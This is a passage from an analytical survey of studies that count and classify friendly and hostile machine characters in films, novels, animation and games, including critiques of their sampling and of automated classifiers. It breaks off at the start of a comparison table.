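Noessel found a slight lead for evil, while Oliveira and Yadollahi found a slight lead for friendliness. The difference may come from their samples, since Noessel counted any artificial mind, whereas Oliveira and Yadollahi looked at social robots, a group that includes few networks like Skynet or mindless soldiers. About a third of Noessel's characters are neutral or mixed, but Oliveira and Yadollahi emphasise the two extremes. This may be partly because of how they label characters. A robot that is charming in one scene and violent in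 the next is "mixed" on Noessel's scale but could serve as an example of either extreme.

Other researchers have sorted fictional robots without counting them, as Cave and Dihal did with their themes. In *Robots In The Theatre And The Media*, Bartneck (2013) argues that most people know robots only from the media, so he offers designers a framework for judging what people expect of a robot. According to Saffari and colleagues, he mainly examined the robots' attitudes and their similarity to humans. *Human-Robot Interaction*, a later textbook by Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues (2024), describes robots that want to become human, robots that rise up against humanity, and superior robots that quietly do good, such as the minister who guides a galactic empire in Isaac Asimov's *Prelude to Foundation*.

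The textbook also sorts robots by whether their bodies and minds resemble those of humans. Data in *Star Trek* has a human-looking body and an unemotional mind, while Johnny Five in *Short Circuit* (1986) has an obviously mechanical body and human feelings. A robot's likeness to humans is separate from its attitude toward them. Data's brother Lore is more like a human because he has emotions, but he wants to enslave humanity.

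### Whether portrayals have changed

Noessel's trend line suggests that AI on screen has grown less threatening since the 1920s. In The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, however, Paula Murphy, who examined more than 50 films with human-level AI for a book, calls the fear of AI "remarkably consistent" across the decades. Fisher also thought that portrayals of AI had hardly changed in 35 years, apart from a slight increase in the number of machines that strive to become human or truly alive.

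These findings may be compatible. Much of the rise in Noessel's scores may come from a few very dark films at the beginning, before the period that Murphy and Fisher had in mind. Fear can also stay constant while tone improves, if filmmakers keep making frightening machines but add friendly ones. In *Terminator 2*, for example, one robot protects a boy whom another is trying to kill.

Noessel's scores stop before chatbots became common. A Turkish researcher covered 2014 to 2024 by taking the most popular film of each year, eleven in all, from the 186 feature films that IMDb tags with "artificial intelligence", and coded each for themes such as support, heroism, ethics and threat. AI is mostly a helper in the six films up to 2019 and is more often manipulative or dangerous after 2020.

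The theme of threat appears in one of the first six films (*Avengers: Age of Ultron*) and in three of the last five (*Superintelligence*, *Don't Look Up* and a *Mission: Impossible* film). This increase from 17% to 60% is based on only four films. If those four were distributed at random over the eleven years, at least three would fall in the last five years about one time in five. Replacing the film for a single year could also make the contrast much weaker or much stronger.

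The choice of films also matters. Three of the five supportive films before 2020 are about Marvel superheroes who get help from a computer assistant, so the friendly period partly reflects the success of one kind of film. *Don't Look Up* is about a comet and has no significant machine character. Its AI consists of the algorithms that shape what people see online. Without it, two of the four later films include a threat.

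Eleven films can show what popular cinema has recently presented as frightening about AI. The Entity in *Mission: Impossible*, for instance, is a program that distorts information and breaks into security systems, not an armed android. The eleven films cannot establish a trend in the 186 films, and the researcher warns against inferring one. Testing for a trend would take a random sample of each year's films, or a sample of thousands, which only software could label in a reasonable time.

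### Who assigned the labels

Noessel and the Turkish researcher each assigned every label themselves, and Saffari and colleagues tagged their own robots. Oliveira and Yadollahi used more than one coder, including Oliveira. Researchers who label their own samples know what they hope to find and may fill gaps in the written rules from memory. Lacy and colleagues' outside coder guards against this risk.

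The Turkish researcher tried to make up for working alone by coding all the films again a week later and comparing the results. This can catch careless errors but not a consistent bias, because a coder who always mistakes a robot's sarcasm for malice will make the same mistake both times.

Noessel describes himself as a liberal feminist whose views may have influenced the labels, and adds that he is not a data scientist. He accepts a little noise in the numbers because he is looking for broad patterns. That is reasonable for the finding that good, neutral and evil characters are about equally common, which would hold even if many labels changed. The finding that evil characters slightly outnumber good ones is much less secure, because a second coder who read a handful of his evil characters as mixed could reverse the order.

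### Which films and which machines

All of these researchers favoured popular films. Saffari and colleagues chose theirs mainly for current popularity, so about a third of the sample came from the latest five years and less than 6% from before 1980. This suited their interest in what people now expect of robots. The minimum score of 5 may also remove some hostile machines. If low-budget films about killer robots tend to get poor ratings, the machines in the sample would seem friendlier than those in films as a whole.

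The films are also mostly in English. Noessel reviewed only films and series in English or with English dubbing or subtitles, and generally chose well-known ones. Saffari and colleagues' films were nearly all in English, most of them from the United States and Western Europe, and they call the absence of Japanese animation "a huge drawback". Bartneck and colleagues describe robots in Japanese media as good-natured characters who help people in their daily lives, such as Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon. If they are right, adding Japanese works would lower the hostile share, but they are giving a general impression and do not support it with a count.

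Franchises also complicate the counts. Saffari and colleagues count a robot that returns in several films once, based on its first appearance. The android from *The Terminator* is therefore counted as the killer of the 1984 film, and its later role as a protector is left out. But each new model gets its own entry. Their list has six from the *Terminator* series, so one franchise supplies more than 5% of the robots, nearly all of them hostile. *Transformers*, which has armies of both good and evil robots, gets a single entry.

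Their list also shows how loosely people use the word "robot". It includes RoboCop, Iron Man and Otto Octavius, the villain of *Spider-Man 2*, who are humans with machine parts or armour. Noessel's rule about artificial minds would exclude all three, and Fisher set aside cyborgs for the same reason. Such characters have human minds, so they reveal little about how writers imagine a machine's attitude toward people.

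Two researchers who pick the same film may count different machines in it. The Turkish researcher classified *Avengers: Age of Ultron* as a threat because of Ultron, a peacekeeping program that decides humanity has to die. Saffari and colleagues' list has only one entry for that film, F.R.I.D.A.Y., the assistant that helps Iron Man. The film is therefore evidence of a dangerous AI in one sample and of a helpful AI in the other.

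### Whether drama needs hostile machines

Participants in the Royal Society workshops said that stories need conflict, which makes dystopias easier to write. Bartneck and colleagues make the same argument about robots, and doubt that a story in which everyone lives happily would hold a large audience. They add that fights between good humans and evil robots are especially appealing because people tend to side with their own group, in this case the whole species. Series such as *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica* create tension by making some robots indistinguishable from humans, so that viewers no longer know whose side a character is on.

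Noessel calls robots, like space aliens, an "easy" villain because viewers can hate them without condemning any country or ideology. A film with human villains has to give them a nationality or a cause, which may offend part of the audience. He expected this commercial advantage to pull his scores down, although he thinks audiences now find purely evil machines unsophisticated.

He also explains why very powerful, kind machines are rare on screen. A machine far more intelligent than any human could foresee its opponents' every move, which leaves a writer with little plot. Writers avoid this by making the machine less clever than it is supposed to be, as with Skynet, or by giving it weaknesses that people can exploit, as in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). If the machine is also benevolent, it solves everyone's problems and there is no story left. Novelists have managed to write about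 such machines, as Banks did with the Minds, but he set much of the action where they are not in control.

If this account is correct, the share of hostile machines in film is weak evidence of what filmmakers expect of real ones. A screenwriter who thinks robots will be harmless still needs something to go wrong in the plot. The share could also rise or fall with fashions in villains, without any change in what people think about AI.

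Drama requires conflict, but the conflict need not come from the machine. In *Robot & Frank* (2012), which Bartneck and colleagues cite as an exception to the usual bleak portrayals, the trouble comes from Frank, a retired burglar who teaches his care robot to help him steal. In *WALL·E*, a robot is the hero and another machine, the ship's autopilot, is the main obstacle. The need for conflict explains why a film has a villain, but further reasons, such as the ones Noessel gives, are needed to explain why that villain is a machine.

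The argument also has different consequences for films and for characters, because a film needs only one villain but can have any number of helpers. If every film had one hostile machine and two friendly ones, a third of the machines would be hostile, which is about the share Noessel found. His figure could therefore hold whether nearly every film about AI has a threatening machine or most have none.

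Noessel labelled only the machines, as did Saffari and colleagues, so researchers would have to label the human characters as well to find out whether films portray machines more negatively than people. If a third of the important humans in the same films are also evil, then a third of the machines being evil is ordinary for action and science fiction, but if only a tenth of the humans are, the films do portray machines as evil more often. The comparison might differ in Japan. Bartneck (2004), in *From Fiction to Science*, observes that good fights evil in popular Japanese manga films just as it does in Western ones, but that the two sides don't correspond to humans and robots.

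## Counts in novels, comics, children's animation and games

Researchers have made only a few counts of machine characters outside film and television for general audiences, and the machines in those counts tend to be friendlier. Osawa and colleagues rated 115 fictional AIs, most of them from novels, on their friendliness to humans, and the average was well above the middle of the scale. A Spanish team found that robots in animated films for young people are mostly friends and helpers. Researchers have interpreted selected video games but have hardly counted the machine characters in games.

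### How friendly 115 fictional AIs are

Of the 115 AIs, 93 first appeared in novels, 12 in comics, seven in films and three in plays. The works date from 1912 to 2019. The team interpreted AI broadly. The oldest entry, from a work by the Czech writer Jaroslav Hašek, is a human cyborg, which Fisher would have excluded.

The experts' friendliness scores run from 0 to 1. The team sorted the AIs into four clusters by their similarity on eleven traits, including language, human shape, connection to a network and friendliness. The standard deviation in the table measures how widely the scores vary within a cluster.

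| Cluster | Typical members | Examples | Number of AIs | Average friendliness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Automatic devices with little language or awareness | KEIGI-1 in *Inter Ice Age 4* | 18 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human | Human-shaped, conscious characters | Astro Boy, robots in Asimov's *I, Robot* | 46 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Buddy | Conscious vehicles and equipment that work with people | HAL 9000, the combat aircraft Yukikaze | 26 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
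| Infrastructure | Networked systems that run facilities or societies | Skynet, Wintermute in *Neuromancer* | 25 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

Osawa and colleagues give no overall average, but it follows from the table if each cluster counts in proportion to its size:

(18 × 0.58 + 46 × 0.84 + 26 × 0.56 + 25 × 0.82) / 115 = 0.73

This average limits how many of the AIs can be hostile. If 0.5 is neutral, which is not stated in the paper, at most about 36% could be unfriendly, and only if each of those scored 0.25 and every other AI scored 1. That is close to the third of screen characters that Noessel rated evil, but he also rated about a third as neutral or mixed. If a third of Osawa's AIs scored 0.5, at most about 14% could score below it. So unless the experts used the scale very differently from Noessel, their sample is friendlier than his.

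The Machine cluster's average score of 0.58 also describes few of its AIs. The standard deviation is 0.43, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so most of these AIs must be at one end of the scale or the other. This makes sense, because their jobs range from babysitting to serving as weapons.

The clusters are a poor guide to attitude. Skynet, for example, is in the Infrastructure cluster, which has the second-highest friendliness score. It is there because it is a powerful, networked system, like the AIs that manage buildings and cities in other stories. If Skynet scored 0, the cluster's other 24 members would average 0.85. The Buddies cluster has the lowest average, possibly because its members' most common job is military.

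Osawa and colleagues mark statistically significant differences between clusters on eight of the eleven traits, but none on friendliness. This may be a mistake, because the gap between Human and Buddy is large enough to be significant under their test if the published averages and standard deviations are right. The omission matters little, because the team used friendliness to form the clusters, so the clusters should differ on it anyway.

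A Czech dissertation, *Robot jako cizinec* ("The Robot as a Stranger"; Tassanyi, 2025), gives a much darker impression of robots in literature. Tassanyi concludes that writers usually portray robots as cold, heartless or dangerous, and rarely portray them positively. She or he reached this view by reading works that mark changes in the robot figure, from *Frankenstein* (1818) to Asimov. Many of the early works come from the American pulp magazines of the 1920s and 1930s, which often showed robots as uncontrollable or destructive, a tradition Asimov deliberately wrote against.

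Both descriptions could be accurate. Only about a tenth of Osawa's AIs date from before the end of the Second World War, and the average publication year is 1981. The rule of keeping only the original of several similar AIs would also have removed most of the pulps' near-identical killer robots. Neither sample shows what an ordinary, forgotten story was like. Researchers need a sample far larger than critics can read for one project, like the one in a computational study of speculative fiction from 1950 to 2015.

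### Robots in animated films for young people

In *Intergenerational differences on the cultural imagery of AI*, Freire-Sánchez, López-González and Rodríguez López-Ros wanted to explain why younger generations perceive AI differently from older ones, and suspected that the films people see as children play a part. They took the 20 highest-rated animated films with AI for viewers aged 6 to 18 on IMDb in July 2023. The ratings range from 8.4 for *WALL·E* to 5.5 for *Ratchet & Clank*.

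They recorded which of fifteen features each film has. They took the features from scholarship on mostly adult science fiction, to see whether children's films share them. The features include machines that rebel, a story set in a dystopian future, and an AI that complies with Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people.

The AI complies with the laws in ten of the 20 films, machines rebel in seven others, and three films have neither feature. Nine films have dystopian elements. Freire-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the intelligent robot in these films is typically a friend, mentor or hero, such as Baymax, the inflatable nurse in *Big Hero 6*. They name only four AIs as villains.

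None of the fifteen features covers what the machine wants for people, so the two closest ones stand in for it. Rebellion is a poor substitute for hostility. Freire-Sánchez and colleagues note that most of the rebellions involve machines leaving the established order or becoming conscious, rather than fighting humans. Ralph, an arcade-game character who is tired of playing the villain, counts as a rebel in both of his films, although he isn't hostile to people. In the other five films with a rebellion, including *The Incredibles* and *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, machines attack people.

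Some of the labels are hard to defend. The paper's text mentions nine rebellions, but its list of films marks seven. The paper also lists two of its four villains, Norm in the *Phineas and Ferb* film and the Rover in *Planet 51*, as robots that obey Asimov's laws. It gives *Meet the Robinsons* as an example of a film with a faithful companion, although its robot, a hat called Doris, enslaves humanity in one possible future. For *WALL·E*, the paper lists the two robot heroes but not the autopilot that opposes them. It reports no check on agreement between coders, which might have caught such cases.

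Three of the supposed AIs aren't machines. Jimmy Neutron is a human boy, Minion in *Megamind* is a fish in a robot suit, and the characters in *Inside Out* are a girl's emotions. Without these films, the AI obeys the laws in eight of 17 films and machines rebel in seven. The main robots in most of the films are still kind, but the films contain more conflict with machines than the summary suggests.

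Freire-Sánchez and colleagues contrast these films with science fiction for adults, in which they say rebellion and catastrophe are common. They took this description from other scholars and did not apply the fifteen features to a matching sample of films for adults. The difference is plausible, because stories for children usually have likeable heroes, but the study doesn't measure it.

Their suggestion that the films helped widen the gap between generations is more speculative, since they surveyed no viewers. Most of the Budapest students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed belong to the generation that grew up with these films, yet many of the students thought first of *The Terminator*. People also see films made for adults, and a frightening machine may be easier to remember than a kind one.

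### Friendly Japanese robots and hostile Western ones

Many writers claim, as the Royal Society did in its press notice, that machines in Western fiction are aggressive and those in Japanese fiction are friendly. Stimson (2014) reports in Anime News Network that the roboticist Heather Knight called Japanese robots "cute and cuddly" and American ones "scary". Her American examples were the Terminator and RoboCop, though RoboCop is a cyborg and the hero of his film.

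An essay in the magazine Philosophy Now contrasts Japanese and Western robots by comparing Astro Boy with the Terminator. Astro Boy is a cartoon character popular with children and the Terminator comes from a horror film, so they would probably differ even if both were American. Joi Ito's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, from the MIT Media Lab, draws on his memories of the anime he watched as a child in Japan. He concedes that Western audiences have friendly robots too, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and Rosie, the maid in *The Jetsons*.

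Some writers try to explain the difference. Bartneck suggested that stories of robots taking over the world are less popular in Japan because Shinto finds the divine in everything, including machines, while Christianity separates creatures with souls from objects without them. In a later chapter, Ōsawa, the first author of the study of 115 AIs, points to the influence of Astro Boy and to Japan's ban on military technology after the Second World War, which steered robotics toward civilian uses. These explanations may be right, but nobody cited here has measured the difference they assume.

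In the master's thesis *God in the Machine*, Holland-Minkley (2010) makes the strongest version of the claim, that the usual roles of robots in American films "almost never appear" in Japanese works and vice versa. Holland-Minkley describes Japanese robots as the equals of humans, as godlike beings or as vessels for gods. The thesis uses popular fiction as evidence of what a society takes for granted, and it accepts that some works won't fit and sets them aside as anomalies. This is a reasonable way to describe a typical Japanese robot, but it can't establish how rare the exceptions are, because their number doesn't affect the conclusion.

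The thesis also compares American films with Japanese anime, so the difference could come partly from the medium or the audience. Most of the films in the Spanish study are American, and their robots are mostly friendly as well. A fair comparison would use animation from both countries, or films for adults from both. Researchers would also have to decide how to count the giant robots of anime. Many are vehicles with a human pilot and no mind of their own, so they have no attitude toward people. Counting them as friendly would make the machine characters in Japanese fiction seem friendlier than they are.

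Osawa and colleagues recorded each AI's friendliness and the country where the work first appeared, so their data could provide a first test of whether friendliness varies by country. Their sample has 55 AIs from Japan, 52 from the United States and eight from elsewhere. But they published no scores by country and offer the full data only on request.

The overall average does limit each country's average. The 115 scores add up to about 84. If every Japanese AI and all eight from elsewhere scored 1, the American AIs' scores would total 21, an average of 0.41. If the American AIs and those eight scored 1 instead, the Japanese average would be 0.44. The published figures are therefore compatible with a large difference in either direction, or with none, but not with nearly all the American AIs being hostile.

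Even a breakdown by country wouldn't settle the matter. The Japanese experts chose the American works, probably from those well known in Japan, and most of the sample is novels, whereas the usual examples of hostile Western machines come from films. Osawa and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may reflect a Japanese cultural background. Saffari and colleagues' film count can't settle it either, because it leaves out anime.

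Whether Japanese people like robots is a separate question, though writers often cite the stories as evidence. According to *Global AI Ethics* (2019), most Japanese families are rather unwilling to use robots as carers for elderly relatives, despite the popularity of Astro Boy. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes Toward Robots* (2008), a study of university staff in Japan and the United States, notes that earlier comparisons tended to recruit visitors to robotics exhibits. These visitors probably like robots more than other people in their countries do.

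*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) draws a similar contrast between Chinese culture, where AI is a force for good, and Western visions of the future, where it is a menace. The paper says that in the common Western story, a machine that becomes conscious "invariably tries to overpower humans". Commander Data and Banks's Minds are exceptions. The paper also says that Chinese science fiction in the early twentieth century was mostly for children and mostly translated from Soviet literature. As with Japan, the difference between countries may partly come from comparing stories for children with stories for adults.

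### Machines in video games

Machine characters are common in video games, which have produced some of the best-known recent ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Video Games*, a short review, lists hostile and helpful examples but doesn't give the proportion of each. The hostile ones include GLaDOS, the computer that runs a deadly testing laboratory in *Portal* (2007), and AM, who appears in a 1995 game based on Ellison's story. The helpful ones include Rush, a companion in *Mega Man 3* (1990), and Claptrap, a robot in *Borderlands* (2009).

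Lamerichs (2021), in *Robots, Androids, and Deities*, interprets about ten games and series from the previous twenty years. They fall into four groups: adorable helpers, androids and cyborgs treated as an underclass, hostile systems, and godlike AIs. Lamerichs chose games that bear on the future of work and in which AI matters to the story, and excluded adaptations, including the game about AM. The groups describe the AIs' roles, so AIs in the same group can have different attitudes toward humans. *Thomas Was Alone*, for example, is in the hostile group, although its AI characters never threaten anyone and sacrifice themselves to free other AIs.

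A larger count is feasible. *The child in games* took 506 successful or acclaimed games from a ten-year period, identified those with child characters, and judged how important each child was. It then recorded the race, gender and age of those with a significant role. The same procedure would work for robots and computers, but attitude is harder to record than age, especially in games.

Characters in games are hard to label consistently, partly because players help decide what a character does. In *Detroit: Become Human* (2018), Markus, an android who leads a movement for android rights, becomes a peaceful protester or a violent rebel depending on the player's choices. A coder could label each version separately, label Markus as mixed, or label him by the path most players take. These methods could give different shares of hostile characters for the same game.

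Length is another obstacle. A modern game can take dozens of hours to finish, so researchers often analyse only ten minutes to an hour of play, usually from the beginning. That is too little to judge a character who changes. GLaDOS starts *Portal* as a guide, gradually becomes sarcastic and threatening, and is the player's companion for part of *Portal 2*. A coder who saw only the opening of the first game might call her helpful. Watching videos of other people playing saves time, but people who play for an audience may choose the most entertaining path. Written plot summaries cover the whole story but lose much of the tone.

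Games also need enemies for the player to fight, and robots are convenient ones, so the choice of what to count matters even more than in film. If a player has one friendly robot companion and destroys 200 identical drones, more than 99% of the machines are hostile, but only one of the two types is hostile.

Games can portray the same machine in contradictory ways. For *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Franco and Qiao-Franco spent six months studying 19 military games, including titles in the *Call of Duty* and *Ghost Recon* series, by watching players' videos and reading fan sites, forums and developers' statements. In the stories, AI weapons threaten humanity's survival, but during play they are easy targets that practised players destroy by the dozen. Few people would enjoy a game in which drones killed them as efficiently as the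 story implies. Franco and Qiao-Franco selected games for their AI weapons, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common hostile machines are in games generally.

Hennig (2020) also stresses in *Playing intelligence* that games represent AI through their rules as well as their stories. A coder who reads only the script would miss part of the portrayal. But the rules mostly show how dangerous or useful a machine is to the player, and reveal little about why it acts. An enemy robot that attacks on sight could be cruel, vengeful or following orders, and the player may never find out which.

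Finding relevant games takes care because players call any computer-controlled opponent "the AI", including human soldiers, zombies and racing drivers. A search of game reviews for "hostile AI" would return many games with no machine characters.

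## Automatic classification of summaries, subtitles and novels

Software can label thousands of plots in a day, so researchers who use it can include forgotten films as well as famous ones. In the largest count of this kind, covering more than 24,000 films, AI is the villain about half the time. That is a higher share than the third of screen characters that Noessel rated evil, but the count did not include a check of how often the software was wrong.

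The simplest programs for analysing plot summaries, subtitles or whole novels count words from a list, such as words that suggest help or harm. Others group passages that share vocabulary, and the researcher then decides what each group is about. A classifier comes closest to a human coder because it assigns each text to a category such as "friend" or "foe". Researchers still need a coding scheme, which may be a word list, a set of names for the groups, or the examples from which a classifier learns.

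Most programs give the same text the same label every time, so running one twice reveals little about its accuracy. A useful check is to compare its labels with those of careful human coders on texts it has not seen before.

### Friend or foe in 24,000 film summaries

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a 2025 article on Stat Significant, a website about statistics and popular culture, trained a model to process more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. The model first determined whether a film has an AI character, such as a robot or virtual assistant, and then classified the character's relationship with humanity, mainly as friend or foe.

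AI characters became much more common in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and they now appear in about 15% of mainstream films. Roughly half of them are villains, a share that has stayed the same for seventy years.

The article overstates the result by interpreting it as "roughly a 50% chance that AI will seek our annihilation". A villain may want to kill one person, or to protect a company's secrets, as Ash does in *Alien*. Fictionphile's blog post *p doom* sorts 61 AI films by ending into those in which people stop the threat, those in which it continues, and those in which AI never threatens humanity's survival. The last group includes violent and bleak films, so a film can have a hostile machine without being about the end of the world.

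A more serious problem is that the article reports no check of the model's accuracy. The model could have found AI characters in films that have none or misjudged the characters it did find, and either mistake could change the villain share considerably.

### Correcting for the software's mistakes

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it finds, and its specificity is the share of other cases it correctly leaves out. The sensitivity and specificity rates in the following examples are invented, because Stat Significant published none.

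Suppose that 5% of 10,000 films have an AI character, and that the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| | Flagged as having an AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films with an AI | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Films without an AI | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 925 flagged films, about 49%, have an AI. The classifier wrongly flags one in twenty films without an AI, but there are so many of these that the false positives outnumber the correct flags. It also makes AI seem almost twice as common as it is, because it flags 9.25% of films when only 5% have an AI.

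These mistakes also affect the villain share. When a film has no AI, neither "friend" nor "foe" is correct, so the label may depend on whether the summary describes any villain. Suppose that 30% of the real AIs are hostile, but the model assigns a hostile AI to 70% of the films it flagged by mistake. The model would then label about 468 of the 925 flagged films as having a hostile AI, or 51%, although the true share is 30%.

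The problem gets worse in decades when few films have AI characters. With the same sensitivity and specificity, if the classifier flagged 15% of a decade's films, about 12% of that decade's films would really have AI characters, and roughly 70% of the flags would be correct. If it flagged 6%, only about 1% of the decade's films would have AI characters, and more than four in five flags would be wrong. The villain share for the 1950s could then be based mostly on films without AI characters.

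The second mistake occurs even if every flagged film really has an AI. The model calls some friendly machines hostile and some hostile machines friendly, so the share it reports is:

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier labels 50% of AIs hostile, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The true share is then (0.5 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 43%. For example, if 300 of 700 AIs are hostile, the classifier correctly labels 270 of them hostile. It also wrongly labels 80 of the other 400 hostile, for a total of 350, or half.

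Such mistakes also hide change over time. In this example, the reported share moves by only seven points for every ten points of real change. A very weak classifier, with 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity, would report 52% if the true share were 20%, and 58% if it were 80%. If the reported villain share stays near half for seventy years, filmmakers' habits may have been stable, or the model may have barely distinguished villains from other characters. Current language models can usually recognise an obvious villain in a summary, so the second explanation may be unlikely, but only a check of the model's labels could rule it out.

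Someone could check the model's labels fairly quickly by reading a few hundred of the summaries and labelling them by hand. A random sample would contain too few AI films, since 200 summaries would include only about ten if 5% of films had an AI. A better sample would include some films the model flagged as having an AI and some it didn't. Each period should also have its own sample, because summaries of older films may be shorter or harder to classify.

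### What a plot summary leaves out

Even a perfect classifier can only label what is in the summary. People who write summaries keep the events that move the plot, so they have to mention a machine that tries to kill the crew but can leave out a machine that only opens the doors. For example, a hand-made table of film machines on a University of Edinburgh website includes the ship's computer from *Alien: Covenant* (2017), and lists its temperament as "helpful" and its role as supporting the plot. A short summary of the film is much more likely to mention David, the android who experiments on people and kills them.

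Summaries therefore probably overstate the hostile share of characters. The effect on the share of films is smaller, because a film with a murderous android contains a hostile machine whether or not the summary mentions the helpful computer. But if the model gives each film one label, it also has to choose between hostile and helpful for films that have both kinds of machine, such as *Terminator 2*.

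Summaries also tend to leave out motives. "The computer kills the crew" could describe a machine that hates people, one that finds them in its way, or one caught between contradictory orders, like HAL. When a summary does mention a motive, it often uses an adjective such as "evil" or "malfunctioning", which reflects the judgement of the Wikipedia editor who wrote it. The classifier then counts these judgements, and nobody knows how often two editors would choose the same adjective.

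### The vocabulary of 113 synopses

Longer texts preserve more detail. For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) searched IMDb for films about robots and AI, selected 113, and used the films' synopses, which follow the plot scene by scene. The synopsis of *2001* includes HAL wishing an astronaut a happy birthday and beating him at chess. The synopses total 565 pages, about five per film.

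They analysed the text with Alceste, a program that reduces words to their basic forms, so that "is" and "were" both become "to be", and cuts the text into short passages. It then groups passages with similar vocabulary. Alceste was able to place 73% of the passages, about 4,000, in six groups, which the researchers named after looking at the typical words and films:

| Group | Share of classified text | Typical words | Typical films |
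|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27% | grab, fire, door, gun | *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22% | ship, fight, rebel, planet | *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 17% | human, created, future, scientist | *Blade Runner*, *Morgan* |
| Production | 14% | tell, must, need, suggest | *Interstellar*, *Sunshine* |
| Rule | 12% | ask, answer, phone, matrix | *The Matrix* and its sequels |
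| Institution | 8% | computer, president, government, military | *Colossus*, *WarGames* |

The figures of 27% for hostile machines and 22% for helpful ones are shares of text, not of machines. A film with a long synopsis counts more than a film with a short one, and a fan who describes a gunfight in detail adds to the "antagonist" share.

The groups also don't match what the machine characters want. Peiro and colleagues print four sample passages for "support", and three mention only rebels and imperial forces, with no machine character. One sample for "antagonist" is a shoot-out in *RoboCop* between a policeman and a gang of criminals. Another describes the Terminator of the second film firing at its enemy to protect a boy, a benevolent act. Alceste seems to have separated space battles from gunfights on the ground, and the researchers' names for the groups then made this look like a difference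 between good and bad AI.

The sample also favours famous series. *Star Wars*, *Terminator*, *Transformers* and *The Matrix* supply 24 of the 113 films. Other films in the sample have no thinking machine in them, such as *The Imitation Game*, a drama about the mathematician Alan Turing. The analysis is a reasonable guide to the settings of AI films, such as wars, laboratories and governments, but it doesn't measure the share of films that portray AI as hostile.

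### Loss of control in film subtitles

Subtitles contain nearly everything the characters say, including the polite remarks of a ship's computer that a summary would omit. Participants at the first Cambridge workshop on AI narratives heard about an analysis of the Open Subtitles Corpus, which contains more than 100,000 film subtitles. According to the Royal Society write-up, control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. The write-up refers readers to Gabriel Recchia's book chapter "The Fall and Rise of AI" for more detail.

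The finding agrees with Cave and Dihal's argument that control separates the hopes from the fears. The Royal Society found the same concern when it brought the public and scientists together to discuss uses of machine learning in areas such as health care and policing. This agreement is some evidence that the researchers at the workshops didn't imagine the theme.

The write-up gives no frequencies, so a recurring motif could appear in a tenth of the films or in nearly all of them. It also doesn't compare these films with others, and characters in films about pilots, spies or marriages talk about control too. Loss of control also doesn't imply hostility, as *WALL·E* shows.

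Subtitles seldom name the speaker, so a program may be unable to determine whether a person or a machine makes a threat. They also leave out what characters do. The Terminator kills many people in the first film but says very little, and WALL·E shows his kindness almost without words, so a program that used only dialogue would collect little information about either.

### Word counts in 39 novels and stories

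A novel includes what the characters do and often why, so its full text should be the best material for finding a machine's attitude. In a Leiden University master's thesis, *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)*, Beentjes (2023) tested whether software could find it there.

Beentjes started from the 300 works that Cave and Dihal surveyed, removed the non-fiction and everything outside those years, and kept the books available from the Internet Archive, an online library. Five additions brought the total to 39. The books are not very independent of one another, because Banks wrote six, and Douglas Adams, William Gibson, Peter F. Hamilton and the team of Frank Herbert and Bill Ransom wrote three each.

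The program first looked for sentences about AI by keeping those with words from a prepared list. It then hid a noun in each remaining sentence and had BERT, an early language model, guess the missing word. If a dictionary classed any guess as a living thing, the program treated the sentence as being about an AI, on the theory that writers describe thinking machines as if they were alive. This also picked up sentences about people, such as "It's a nice town with nice people!" from *The Stepford Wives* and a remark about a prince's age from *Cinder*. Beentjes concluded that the method had found too many sentences and needed revision.

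Next, Beentjes made two lists of about 70 words each, one for "helpful" and one for "doom", and counted how often the words occurred. In 27 of the 39 books, at least one word in a thousand was on the helpful list, while only two books reached that level for doom. Beentjes then examined some of the matches. In "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the program found four sentences with helpful words, none of which describes a helpful machine. In one, a character begs others to "help him". In another, tormenting people would "never serve to diminish" AM's hatred, and the program counted "serve". The book with the most doom words, *The Ascension Factor*, is set on a planet called Pandora, a name on the doom list because of Pandora's box.

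Beentjes also measured mood with VADER, a tool designed mainly for social media posts, which scores the words in a sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Positive words outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 39 books according to the thesis's table, or 35 according to its text. The margin could be small, as in *I, Robot*, where 5.9% of the words were positive and 5.0% negative. In 27 of the books, the mood was lower at the end than at the beginning.

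A book's mood can be very different from its machines' attitude toward humans. *The Stepford Wives*, in which men replace their wives with robots, never drops to a negative score. *Oryx and Crake*, in which a plague kills most of humanity, has the most positive ending of all 39 books. Banks's *Consider Phlebas* belongs to the series with the benevolent Minds, but it is among the five negative books because it is a war story. The program also gave "No sign of wreckage, damage, bodies" a negative score because it counted words like "damage" and missed the negation.

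A test for joy and fear did worse. The program marked "School was over and the Easter holidays had begun" as fearful, and Beentjes discarded those results. Beentjes still concludes that speculative fiction leans positive and probably does little to stoke fear of AI. Showing that it leans positive would require a comparison with novels without machines, because stories may use more positive words than negative ones whatever their subject. The thesis also did not survey readers, which would be needed to judge the effect on fear of AI.

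These errors come mostly from counting words without their context. A newer language model that reads whole chapters would probably avoid many of them, including the one involving the planet called Pandora. Its error rates would still have to be measured against a hand-labelled sample. Beentjes at least published examples of the mistakes, which Stat Significant did not.

### Hand counts and automatic counts compared

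The table gives each study's hostile share or, where it has none, the nearest figure.

| Study | Labels | Sample | Unit | Hostile share or nearest figure | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
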